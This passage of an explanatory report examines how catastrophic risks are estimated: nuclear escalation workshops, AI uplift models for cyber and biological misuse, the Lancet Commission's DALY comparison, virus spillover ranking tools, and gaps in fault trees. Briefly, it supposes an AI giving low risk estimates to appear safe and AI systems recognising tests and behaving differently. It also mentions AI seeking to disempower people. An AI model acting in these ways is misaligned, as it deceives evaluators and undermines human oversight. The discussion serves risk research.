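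For one of the China crises, participants' estimates of the probability of an attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the expected wait for such an attack would be about eleven seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance arrives at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% arrives at one in ten billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. The Carnegie researchers suspect that participants who gave the very smallest numbers all meant roughly the same thing, that an attack is almost impossible. But they think the gap between one in 100,000 and one in ten billion is probably a real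 disagreement.

Expertise did not explain the differences. Estimates were equally scattered among forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts, so an organiser could not have narrowed the range by inviting only one kind of participant.

The participants' estimates also conflicted with what they said in discussion. They stressed how uncertain they were about the way a crisis would unfold, yet on average a participant's figures implied that an all-out war would come about by one particular route up the ladder, out of sixteen possible routes, 70% to 75% of the time. Participants disagreed about which route was most likely, and each crisis had between five and eight different favourites. Many people probably find it easier to picture one sequence of events than to spread probability over sixteen, and their estimates reflect the sequence they pictured.

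The workshops agreed more about where prevention would help. The researchers calculated how much a 1% reduction in the chance of each step would lower the chance of an attack on an American state. The rankings were similar across the workshops, with the steps near the top of the ladder first. This order partly follows from the model. If every war climbed the ladder one step at a time, reducing the chance of any step by 1% would reduce the final probability by 1%. The later steps rank higher because some routes skip the early ones.

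Participants struggled to think of practical measures for those later steps and mostly recommended policies they would probably have recommended before the exercise. The finding on nuclear alerts was more useful. The estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance it would do so before 100 more people had died. The researchers suggest paying more attention to preventing early alerts, which governments understand better than the later steps because alerts have happened before.

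### From benchmark scores to probabilities

In SaferAI's cyber models, experts estimate how an AI system's test performance translates into what a criminal could do with it. To use invented figures, an expert might say that a step in an attack succeeds 30% of the time without AI, 40% with an AI that can solve a moderately difficult task, and 55% with one that can solve the hardest. When a developer releases a new system, the analyst uses its benchmark result to find the matching estimate, without consulting the experts again. Murray and colleagues value this because AI systems change faster than anyone can organise expert panels.

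But a new score is evidence only about the AI. The step from 40% to 55% still rests on the experts' original judgment, and if that judgment was wrong, the model will keep producing wrong answers even as the test results become more accurate. The experts were also least sure about the cases that matter most. On Murray and colleagues' panel of nine cybersecurity specialists, disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. It was also much greater for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities.

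Murray and colleagues point out that people can at least see when the models are wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage but the yearly figures for cybercrime barely change, someone should review the model. This check works for common crimes but not for rare catastrophes.

A study of biological risk shows the appeal and the weakness of mapping AI capabilities to probabilities of catastrophe. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an AI system could match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain safeguards. Most of the experts didn't expect an AI to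 match the virologists before 2030, but an OpenAI system had done so by April 2025.

The risk had therefore already increased fivefold by the experts' own figures. They might instead have decided after hearing the news that the test measured less than they had thought. A conditional estimate describes what people expect to believe after an event, but they may react differently when it happens.

### Simulated experts

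Expert panels are slow, and few people know both AI and the details of a particular crime, so Murray and colleagues had Claude play five invented experts for most of their cyber models. A human specialist checked all of Claude's uplift estimates for implausible ones.

Claude's estimate of the increase in damage was much smaller than the human panel's in the one scenario that both covered. The gap came mainly from quantities such as the number of attackers, and it widened as the benchmark tasks became harder. Claude's probabilities for the steps of the attack were close to the panel's. Its ranges were narrower than the panel's, especially for the most capable systems.

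Using an AI to estimate the danger from AI is circular. An AI system might misjudge what systems like it can do, perhaps because most of what it learned describes older ones. A system that was trying to appear safe could also give low estimates. The narrow ranges and low increases in this comparison are consistent with either problem, but also with the AI being right and the humans exaggerating.

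Comparing the AI's estimates with those of experts is also circular, because the AI learned from text that experts wrote. When the estimates match, the AI may only be repeating what the same literature led the experts to think. The match shows that the AI can stand in for a panel, but not that the panel is accurate, and no one has tested the panel's answers against real attacks.

Five simulated experts also aren't five sources of information. When n estimates have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is

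variance of one estimate × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The average of five independent experts' estimates has a fifth of the variance of a single estimate. If the correlation between the estimates is 0.9, which is plausible when one AI simulates all five experts, the average has 92% of the variance of a single estimate, so the other four experts add almost nothing even though the report lists five. Human experts who have read the same papers also have correlated estimates, though probably less so.

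Simulated panels seem most useful for finding out which inputs matter. An analyst can run one thousands of times at little cost, see which estimates change the result, and ask human specialists only about those. Jackson and colleagues describe getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as a challenge for Bayesian networks in general. This would be easier if the experts had fewer probability tables to fill in.

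### Measuring an input instead

Researchers can measure some inputs instead of relying on judgment. For example, many models of biological misuse include an input for how much AI helps a person with no laboratory training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling parts of the process of making a virus. Half could use AI systems as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

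About 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five people). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. None of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

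The AI systems of mid-2025 did very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and an expert who looked only at those scores could easily have expected a large effect. The trial is a reason to doubt that a high score on a written test translates directly into practical skill in the laboratory. It doesn't refute the 1.5% estimate for epidemics, which also covers people with scientific training.

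Measuring the input still leaves a wide range. Because so few people finished, the results for the whole sequence are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about four-fifths to nearly tripling it. A modeller would also have to choose between the result for the sequence, which shows no benefit, and the one for single tasks, which suggests some. AI systems have improved a great deal since the trial, so an analyst has to use judgment to adjust the result for current systems. Even so, the trial rules out some of the larger effects that an expert might have guessed, and another team can repeat it with newer systems.

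### The Lancet Commission's common scale

In October 2026 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of 17 threats to health this century, which includes nuclear war and the malicious use of AI alongside obesity and air pollution. It compared them using disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes the measure as the expected difference in DALYs, from 2025 to 2100, between a plausible worst and a plausible best scenario for each threat. The commission calls this loss "amenable", meaning that policy could prevent it.

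Every threat on the list exceeds one billion DALYs, whereas COVID-19 caused roughly 500 million. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* puts malicious AI at about 10.4 billion and calls this similar to obesity, although Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, puts obesity at 23 billion. The Commission placed AI and nuclear war in a separate category because they could cause human extinction this century. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely to matter before 2100.

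For obesity, the Commission could project from decades of health records. For AI, it had no such records, and Anderson traces its probabilities of extinction to the 2022 tournament: 0.4% from the superforecasters and 3% from the AI experts. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice between them. If extinction happened around 2062, halfway through the period, about ten billion people would each lose some 38 years before 2100, or 380 billion years in total. Multiplying by 3% gives 11 billion and multiplying by 0.4% gives 1.5 billion. AI makes the list either way, but with the higher figure it ranks with the largest threats, and with the lower one it only just qualifies. (The Commission's own calculation may differ, since it would also have to include disasters that people survive.)

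"Amenable" also means something different for obesity than for AI. Governments have some evidence of what reduces obesity, so the gap between the best and worst scenarios gives some indication of what they could achieve. For AI, the gap may partly reflect how little anyone knows. CNN reports that the Commission found "wide divergence" among forecasters, and more disagreement could widen the gap even if no new policy became available.

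The tournament took place in 2022, and its participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their estimates of extinction risk might be too low for the same reason, though faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is more dangerous. Anderson contrasts the 3% with an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at above 10%. That is one person's estimate, and nobody has a record of accuracy on such questions that would show which estimate is more accurate.

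The label on the AI entry can also mislead. The Commission lists bioweapons and attacks on hospitals' computers among the dangers of malicious use, but Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes it as also including loss of control, in which an AI system with its own goals seeks to disempower people. The tournament's question likewise covered extinction from AI of any kind. A health ministry that read the entry as an estimate of deliberate misuse, and spent its money on stopping criminals and terrorists, would address only part of the risk the forecasters had in mind.

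## How well virus risk rankings predict spillover and pandemics

Animal viruses infect people often enough that forecasts can be checked against past cases, which is impossible for forecasts of human extinction. Grange, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the risk of animal-to-human spillover for newly discovered viruses*, count just over 250 viruses that have passed from animals to people (called spillover) and caused disease. Most spillovers don't lead to epidemics, and according to *Through an ecological lens*, only a small subset involve viruses that can spread between people. West Nile virus, for example, infects thousands of Americans a year but spreads mainly among birds, through mosquitoes.

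Risk-ranking tools score animal viruses by their apparent risk of infecting people or causing a pandemic. The scores aren't probabilities, but researchers can compare them with what the viruses have done, so the tools are easier to test than a fault tree for nuclear war.

### How the tools turn evidence into a score

Grange and colleagues built SpillOver, a public website that ranks viruses found in wild animals. They started with 50 possible risk factors, such as how many species carry a virus and how closely people live with those animals. They invited 150 experts to rate each factor's importance from 0 to 3, and 65 did. The experts also rated their own knowledge of each factor, and the answer of a self-described "master" counted sixteen times as much as a novice's.

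The final tool uses 31 factors. Each virus gets a level from 0 to 5 on every factor, and its score is the sum of

influence of the factor × level / 3

Livestock density, for example, has an influence of 2.175, so a virus found where livestock are densest gets 2.175 × 5/3, or about 3.6 points.

If nobody knows a virus's level on a factor, the tool uses the midpoint, 2.5. If researchers have found the virus in several places, it uses the highest level among them. This second rule tends to raise the levels of viruses that scientists have studied a lot. If each place where a virus turns up is equally likely to have a level of 1, 3 or 5, a virus found in one place has an average level of 3, but one found in five has an average of 4.7, even if it is no more dangerous.

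The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began work on the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) in 2010. Before 2009, much of the attention had been on H5N1 bird flu, according to *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness*, but the 2009 pandemic came from an H1N1 virus.

*Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) describes IRAT, in which specialists score a virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements, including human infections, spread between laboratory animals and existing immunity in people. Two weighted averages of these scores rate the risk that the virus will start to spread steadily between people (the emergence score) and the harm it would then do (the impact score).

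A panel of 29 experts ranked the ten elements by importance for each question, and a standard formula turned the ranks into weights. The first element gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)/10, or 0.293. The second gets the same sum without the leading 1, or 0.193, and the last gets 0.01. (The 2015 article prints 0.001 for the last, apparently by mistake, since the weights would then add up to less than 1.) The experts ranked human infections first for emergence and spread between animals second, but the one-and-a-half-to-one ratio between their weights comes from the formula, which uses no information about influenza.

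The World Health Organization introduced its own version, the Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment (TIPRA), in 2016. According to *Use of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool for Prepandemic Preparedness* (Burke and Trock, 2018), TIPRA takes the same approach with fewer elements. Experts first assess whether people already have immunity to the virus, which determines whether they should score it.

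The makers of all three tools say the tools can't predict the next pandemic, and present the scores as a way to decide which viruses deserve attention first. But in June 2026 *CEIRR Risk Assessment Pipeline executive reports on H5N1 highly pathogenic avian influenza*, a paper from a network of influenza laboratories, described IRAT and TIPRA as giving "quantitative estimates of the likelihood of a pandemic". An emergence score of 6 doesn't mean a 6% chance, or twice the chance of a virus that scores 3. Trock and colleagues themselves warn that the numbers can create an unfounded sense of precision.

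### Testing SpillOver

Grange and colleagues ranked 887 viruses, and the top twelve had all infected people before. They described this as "validating the risk assessment". Lassa virus came first and SARS-CoV-2 came second.

SARS-CoV-2's second place was not a forecast, because the pandemic had already begun. The only animals in the virus's record were zoo tigers, zoo lions and mink, which had presumably caught it from people. Grange and colleagues attributed the ranking to a lack of data and expected the virus to rise, and by August 2024 it was first.

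The 2021 list ranked monkeypox virus 24th, a year before mpox spread to more than a hundred countries. This may be the list's closest thing to a forecast, but the virus had already been infecting people for decades, and its score reflected that.

Budeski and Lipsitch (2025), in *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction*, tested how much the ranking depended on such knowledge. They took the scores of the more than 800 viruses on the website in May 2024. Of the 31 factors in the scores, they identified eight that rise once a virus has infected people or spread widely among them, including the three that the experts had considered most important. They then recalculated every score without these eight factors and checked how well the old and new scores separated viruses known to infect people from the rest.

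Their measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen human virus scores higher than a randomly chosen non-human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The original scores had an AUROC of 0.94, which fell to 0.73 without the eight factors.

The top ten also changed, with SARS-CoV-2 dropping from first to seventh and nine new viruses replacing the rest. One of the nine is a coronavirus that has infected people. The other eight, seven coronaviruses and a hantavirus, are not known to have done so. These eight are closer to real predictions than anything in the original top ten, because future spillovers could show whether they were ranked correctly.

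Even 0.73 may overstate the tool's performance. Two of the remaining factors that best separated the groups were the number of host species and the geographical range of the virus, and scientists look harder for the hosts of a virus that has made people ill. The score could also understate performance, because some viruses in the non-human group may have infected people without anyone noticing. Grange and colleagues point out that coronaviruses often cause mild illness or none. If the tool ranked those viruses highly, the test counted correct answers as mistakes.

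Budeski and Lipsitch say that an ideal test would score viruses using only what scientists knew just before past spillovers, then check whether those that later infected people scored higher than the rest. They admit that this knowledge could be hard to reconstruct. They also doubt that adding up factors is the right method, because a spillover requires several conditions at once. A virus that can't enter human cells isn't dangerous, but a sum would still give it points for nearby livestock.

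### Influenza scores and later events

IRAT also uses human infections as an input and gives them the most weight in its emergence score. This is less circular than in SpillOver, because the emergence score rates the risk of sustained spread between people, which none of the viruses had achieved when CDC scored them.

The record since 2011 offers only weak tests of the rankings. In December of that year, after 12 Americans had caught an H3N2 virus that circulates in pigs, experts gave it a fairly high score of 6.5 for emergence. The next year 309 people caught it, mostly from pigs, but it didn't spread through communities, which was the risk the score was meant to measure. The experts then lowered the score to 6.1 because new studies had found that many adults already had some immunity.

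The first emergence score for H7N9, a bird flu virus, lacked an important input. China reported the first three human cases in March 2013, and experts scored the virus in April, before anyone had results on whether it spread between laboratory animals. With a 1 for that element, the score was 5.2. Burke and Trock report that a 7 would have raised it to 6.4 and a 10 to 7.0. When the first animal results arrived in May, the experts chose 7.

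By 2017, experts had scored 14 viruses, and a strain of H7N9 had the highest combined risk. None of the 14 has caused a pandemic, but this doesn't show that the scores were wrong, because there has been no influenza pandemic since IRAT came into use. That isn't surprising if pandemics of all kinds together arrive about three times a century. Nobody seems to have published a test of IRAT or TIPRA like the one Budeski and Lipsitch carried out on SpillOver.

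### H5N1 from 2004 to 2026

H5N1 has the longest series of scores. The figures for the 2024 Texas strain come from CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024), and those for the mink strain are derived from the changes reported there. CDC's *Results of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* (2025) covers the two latest strains.

| H5N1 strain | Scores from | Emergence | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
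| Vietnam, 2004 | By 2015 | 5.18 | 6.60 |
| Mink farm in Spain, 2022 | 2023 | 5.13 | 6.24 |
| Patient in Texas, 2024 | June 2024 | 5.79 | 6.12 |
| California and Washington State, 2024 | May 2025 | Moderate | Moderate |

The emergence score rose in 2024 after the virus had begun spreading among American dairy cattle and infecting farm workers. The element for spread between laboratory animals accounted for much of the increase. Earlier strains of this branch of H5N1 had not spread significantly through the air between animals in experiments, but the Texas strain infected four of six ferrets that way, and experts gave it a 7 for this element. If they had given it the 3 that the Vietnamese strain received, its emergence score would have been 5.02, below that of the older strain.

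All these strains are in the moderate category, which runs from 4.0 to 7.9 and is too broad to be very informative. If the experts had given the Texas strain the maximum of 10 for human infections, an element that includes how far a virus spreads between people, its emergence score would have risen only to 7.3, which is still moderate.

The scores are also easy to confuse with assessments of current risk. A virus that poses little risk to most people today can still deserve a vaccine in case it changes. CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025) rated the current risk from H5N1 as low for the general public and moderate to high for people in contact with infected animals. In May 2026 the international organisations for food, health and animal health, using data up to 1 March, also rated the global risk from H5 bird flu viruses as low, and the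 risk to people who are often exposed as low to moderate (FAO/WHO/WOAH, 2026).

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose there are 100,000 animal viruses, ten of which could cause a pandemic, and a test that correctly classifies 99% of both the dangerous and the harmless ones. The test would flag nearly all of the ten, but it would also flag 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000 viruses, so only about one in a hundred flagged viruses would be dangerous.

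The result depends on how rare the dangerous viruses are. The same test would do much better on 250 viruses that had already infected people, if five of those could cause a pandemic:

| | All animal viruses | Viruses that have infected people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of viruses | 100,000 | 250 |
| Could cause a pandemic | 10 | 5 |
| Correct alarms | 9.9 | 4.95 |
| False alarms | 999.9 | 2.45 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1% | 67% |

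A list with 99% false alarms can still be useful, because a laboratory that studied the 1,010 flagged viruses would find almost all the dangerous ones after examining about 1% of the total. But no existing tool is nearly this accurate. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with an AUROC of 0.73 that flagged a tenth of the harmless viruses would catch only about 34% of the dangerous ones, compared with 82% for a tool with an AUROC of 0.94. Among the 100,000 viruses, the less accurate tool would flag about 10,000 to find three or four of the ten dangerous ones. Even that result assumes that SpillOver identifies pandemic viruses as well as it identifies viruses that infect people, which nobody has tested.

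### Should money go to ranking or surveillance?

In 2018 the virologists and evolutionary biologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* that governments should spend money on surveillance instead of prediction. They expected large surveys of animal viruses to teach scientists a lot about evolution but do little to prevent outbreaks. There are too many viruses, and too few have emerged in people, to predict which will be next. They thought watching for unusual infections in people, especially where people and animals are in close contact, would be cheaper and more effective. They also worried that the public would lose trust in scientists who promised to predict pandemics and then failed.

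Michelle Wille, Jemma Geoghegan and Holmes added in 2021 that the data behind risk rankings are incomplete and biased, so the rankings mostly identify the animals that scientists have studied most. SpillOver's rule of using the highest level from any detection has this weakness. The fall from 0.94 to 0.73 shows how much of SpillOver's apparent accuracy came from viruses already known to be dangerous.

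The team behind SpillOver tested samples from nearly 75,000 wild animals over ten years and found 721 new viruses. They cite an estimate that mammals and birds carry about 1.67 million more. No laboratory can study them all, but Grange and colleagues say a ranking can help scientists choose which to study. They add that people could reduce their contact with the animals that carry the riskiest viruses. In UC Davis' *Ranking virus spillover risk*, Jonna Mazet, one of the tool's creators, says it can help people act before a pandemic starts.

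Researchers have used SpillOver in roughly this way. *Detection of Alpha- and Betacoronaviruses in Miniopterus fuliginosus and Rousettus leschenaultii* describes coronaviruses found in two species of Sri Lankan bat. To judge how dangerous these viruses were, the researchers looked up their closest relatives on SpillOver's list, one of which ranked 14th. This was easy to do and gave them some idea of where to look next. But Grange and colleagues write that two viruses can be nearly identical even when only one can infect people, so a relative's rank is a poor guide to how dangerous a new virus is.

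The critics have the better argument about unknown wildlife viruses. Surveillance covers only viruses that have already infected someone, so a much larger share of its alarms would be correct. It also doesn't require finding the virus in an animal first. SARS-CoV-2 was in no public database before people fell ill, so no ranking could have included it.

The case for ranking is stronger for influenza. IRAT's experts mostly score viruses that surveillance has already found in people or livestock, and they have results from laboratory experiments. Officials could also see from the range of possible scores for H7N9 in April 2013 which experiment mattered most.

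IRAT has had a more modest role in vaccine decisions. In 2014 the experts compared ten groups of H5N1 viruses to help the government choose one for the national vaccine stockpile. The government picked the group with the third-highest score, partly because of production deadlines and existing contracts. This seems a reasonable way to use the scores, since the top three were within 0.4 points of one another.

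### AI benchmarks as risk scores

AI benchmark scores also serve as a proxy for harm. Jackson and colleagues report that benchmarks are much more useful for showing whether a capability exists than for showing how likely people are to use it or how much damage they would do. In this respect, a benchmark is more like the ferret experiment than the whole IRAT score. The ferret result counts for 19% of a virus's emergence score, and experts judge the rest from evidence about people, animals and the virus. Many AI safety frameworks, by contrast, call for new safeguards when a system reaches a set benchmark score.

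The workshop's participants were also concerned about saturation, which happens when most leading systems get nearly full marks and the test can no longer distinguish them. IRAT's experts had a similar problem in 2014, when all the H5N1 viruses would have scored practically the same on five of the ten elements. They dropped those five and compared the viruses on the rest. AI evaluators can also replace a saturated test, but the capability it measured can still matter, just as all the H5N1 viruses still caused severe disease.

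An AI system may recognise a test and behave differently, which a virus in a laboratory ferret cannot do. A developer may also train a system to do well on a particular benchmark. The participants listed both as reasons for caution, and broadly agreed that evaluators should design benchmarks for specific risk scenarios instead of using general ones.

Researchers could in principle test AI benchmarks the way Budeski and Lipsitch tested SpillOver, by recording each system's scores at its release and later checking whether criminals used the higher-scoring systems more. But the records for this are poor. Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether AI played a part in an attack, and that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause. A popular system would also be involved in more crimes simply because more people use it.

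Comparisons with a world without AI will also become harder, because fewer attacks without AI will be available as a baseline once attackers use it routinely. The participants thought researchers might eventually be able to measure uplift only by recruiting people for experiments.

### What modellers can check without a catastrophe

Modellers usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers can do with a flood model and records of floods. AI catastrophes haven't happened, and Jackson and colleagues add that near misses are badly documented. Workshop participants didn't agree on what standard of validation would be enough, but they identified some partial checks.

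One check is to vary the inputs and see how much the result changes. If a large change in an input barely affects the result, an error in that input matters less. Another check is to see whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass both checks and still misrepresent the risk.

A virus risk tool can easily seem reliable when checked against expert opinion, even if it predicts poorly. CDC recalculated the Texas strain's scores using the lowest and highest expert opinions on two disputed elements, and the strain stayed in the moderate category both times. The category is so broad that this result was nearly guaranteed. Even complete agreement among SpillOver's experts about which factors matter most would not have revealed that the top three depended on past spillovers.

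Testing one part of a model against an experiment is more informative. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the experiment's result with the model's estimate before adding that result to the model. A model that already contains the result will agree with it automatically, much as SpillOver agreed with the list of known human viruses.

The 2026 trial with laboratory novices could serve as such a check. A model that assumed AI of that generation tripled the chance of success at a typical task would have failed, because the trial's range ended at a 2.62-fold increase. A model that assumed a 50% increase would have passed, but passing would support only that one estimate. The trial can't show how many people would attempt an attack or what they would do after leaving the laboratory.

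The participants also recommended keeping a list of every assumption in a model, with the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. Modellers would then revise the model when something undermined an assumption, such as the release of a much more capable system or a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. CDC did this when it rescored H7N9 within a month because the animal results had arrived. AI modellers may find it harder to learn that something has changed, because some of the most useful evidence is in usage logs held by the companies that sell AI systems.

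## Pathways the model leaves out

A modeller can record and check every assumption in a model and still miss a whole route to the disaster. Risk analysts call the resulting doubt completeness uncertainty. In 2024 the National Academies committee on nuclear risk wrote that a reliable analysis needs an "in principle complete" description of how the disaster could happen. In practice, nobody can prove that a list of routes is complete.

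Suppose a disaster can happen through five pathways, and a model includes three of them, with correct rates of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002 a year. These add up to 0.017, and the two missing pathways can only raise the total, whatever their rates, so 0.017 is a lower bound on the true rate.

But the sum is a lower bound only if the listed rates are correct. If the analyst overestimated each rate by a factor of two, the model gives 0.034 when the listed routes actually contribute 0.017. If the missing routes add 0.004, the true rate is 0.021, which is still below the model's total. A model that leaves out a safeguard will also overestimate the rate of every route that the safeguard would block. Jackson and colleagues note that leaving out interactions among attackers, defences and AI systems can make an estimate too high or too low.

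A single missing pathway can add more risk than all the pathways in the model combined. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the electrical cables for different safety systems ran too close together. The fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. If each system fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion. If there is also one chance in 100,000 of a fire that disables all five, a model that omits the fire underestimates the chance of losing them all by a factor of about 100,000.

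Monte Carlo simulation doesn't help with this problem, because its range can be narrow even when the largest danger isn't in the model.

### The car that won't start

People are bad at noticing what a fault tree leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

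Two other groups of students saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned them that the remaining categories probably didn't cover every possibility. If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' whole share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

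| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

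The 46.8% is the first group's combined share for the three removed branches and "all other problems". Students who saw the shorter tree gave most of that missing share to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, shortening the tree also lowered people's estimates of how likely starting failures were overall.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" by 38 percentage points and raised it by about 16, or 41% of the right amount. Students who saw the same shortened tree raised theirs by only 16% of the right amount. The groups of mechanics were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the mechanics still missed more than half of the probability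 that belonged to the removed branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may not think of causes that aren't in front of them. They may be unsure what a branch covers, and so count a missing cause under one of the remaining labels. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The results supported the first two.

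It matters to a modeller which of these is happening, because someone who counts a faulty starter motor under "battery" may still get the total right, but someone who never thinks of the starter motor will get a total that is too low.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. An analyst who asks experts about fourteen routes to a disaster may therefore get a higher total than one who asks about seven, even if both lists cover the same events. This is the reverse of Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, in which adding steps to a chain lowers the estimate.

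### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculation can also be wrong because of a bad theory or an arithmetic mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that covers all of these errors. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A report that estimates the risk gives only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The probability that people care about is

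P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and gives that one chance in a thousand too. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

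or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the reader's answer would hardly change if the report had claimed one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to legal disputes over dangerous experiments, and mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below one in 10^40. With the same two judgments about the argument, the reader should still say one in a million.

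Most arguments probably have more than a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate should be higher. Hospital staff, who know that a mistake could kill someone, get the dose of a drug wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, when people gave odds of at least a million to one that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes of death, they were wrong 10% of the time.

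The 2006 bioterrorism assessment provides an example from risk analysis itself, since even the corrected formula for repeated attacks was wrong.

Ord and colleagues divide the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate if the theory is, and that the calculations are correct. With invented figures of 99.9%, 95% and 99%, the whole argument has about a 94% chance of being sound. A missing pathway makes the model inadequate, and for nuclear war or AI, the model's adequacy is probably the least likely of the three to hold.

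One objection is that a flawed argument could just as easily have overestimated the risk. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is as low as one in a billion, nearly any other value would be higher. This is convincing for very low estimates, such as Fouchier's one laboratory pandemic in 33 billion years, but it doesn't apply to estimates of a few per cent. The 2013 nuclear fault tree gives a mean of 2% a year. If there is an even chance that the model is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 0.2%, the combined figure is 1.1%. If the true risk in that case is 10%, the combined figure is 6%. To choose between these figures, the reader has to estimate the risk of nuclear war without the model, even though the model was meant to provide that estimate.

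Another objection is that no argument can rule out its own errors, so the correction never ends. Ord and colleagues agree that some doubt always remains, but say that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, the second term then falls from one in a million to one in a billion. This reduction depends on the flaws being independent, and two models built from the same list of pathways will both miss whatever isn't on it.

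### A longer list

The most obvious remedy is to look for more pathways, as Baum and colleagues did for nuclear war in 2018. They set out 14 scenarios that they thought might cover the entire range. Six begin with a threat other than a nuclear attack. The threat can arise in a crisis, a war that a nuclear-armed state fights directly, or a war in which it supports another country, and in each case the escalation can be intentional or inadvertent. The other eight begin with a false belief that a nuclear attack is under way, caused, for example, by a technical fault, a military exercise or the accidental explosion of a weapon. The 2013 fault tree belongs to this second group.

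The total yearly rate of nuclear war is

(rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that a false belief leads to a launch)

The two branches leave little gap between them, because a country that starts a nuclear war either believes it is already under nuclear attack or doesn't. An analyst can make any list complete by dividing the possibilities into one category and everything else, but the categories then become very broad. There are seven years of records on American false alarms, but no comparable records on how often threats of every kind lead to a first strike. The National Academies committee describes choosing the level of detail as a balancing act. Every added detail makes a scenario less likely, but a very broad scenario may leave out what a decision depends on.

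Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. To estimate probabilities from these, they would need to know how close each incident came to war, and specialists disagree. Some argue that many came quite close, and others that none has come close since the Second World War. By some accounts, even the Soviet submarine in the Cuban missile crisis was never close to firing its nuclear torpedo. Baum and colleagues decided that any probabilities would involve too much guesswork, so they gave none. The 2018 model covers far more routes to nuclear war than the 2013 one, but it has no total probability.

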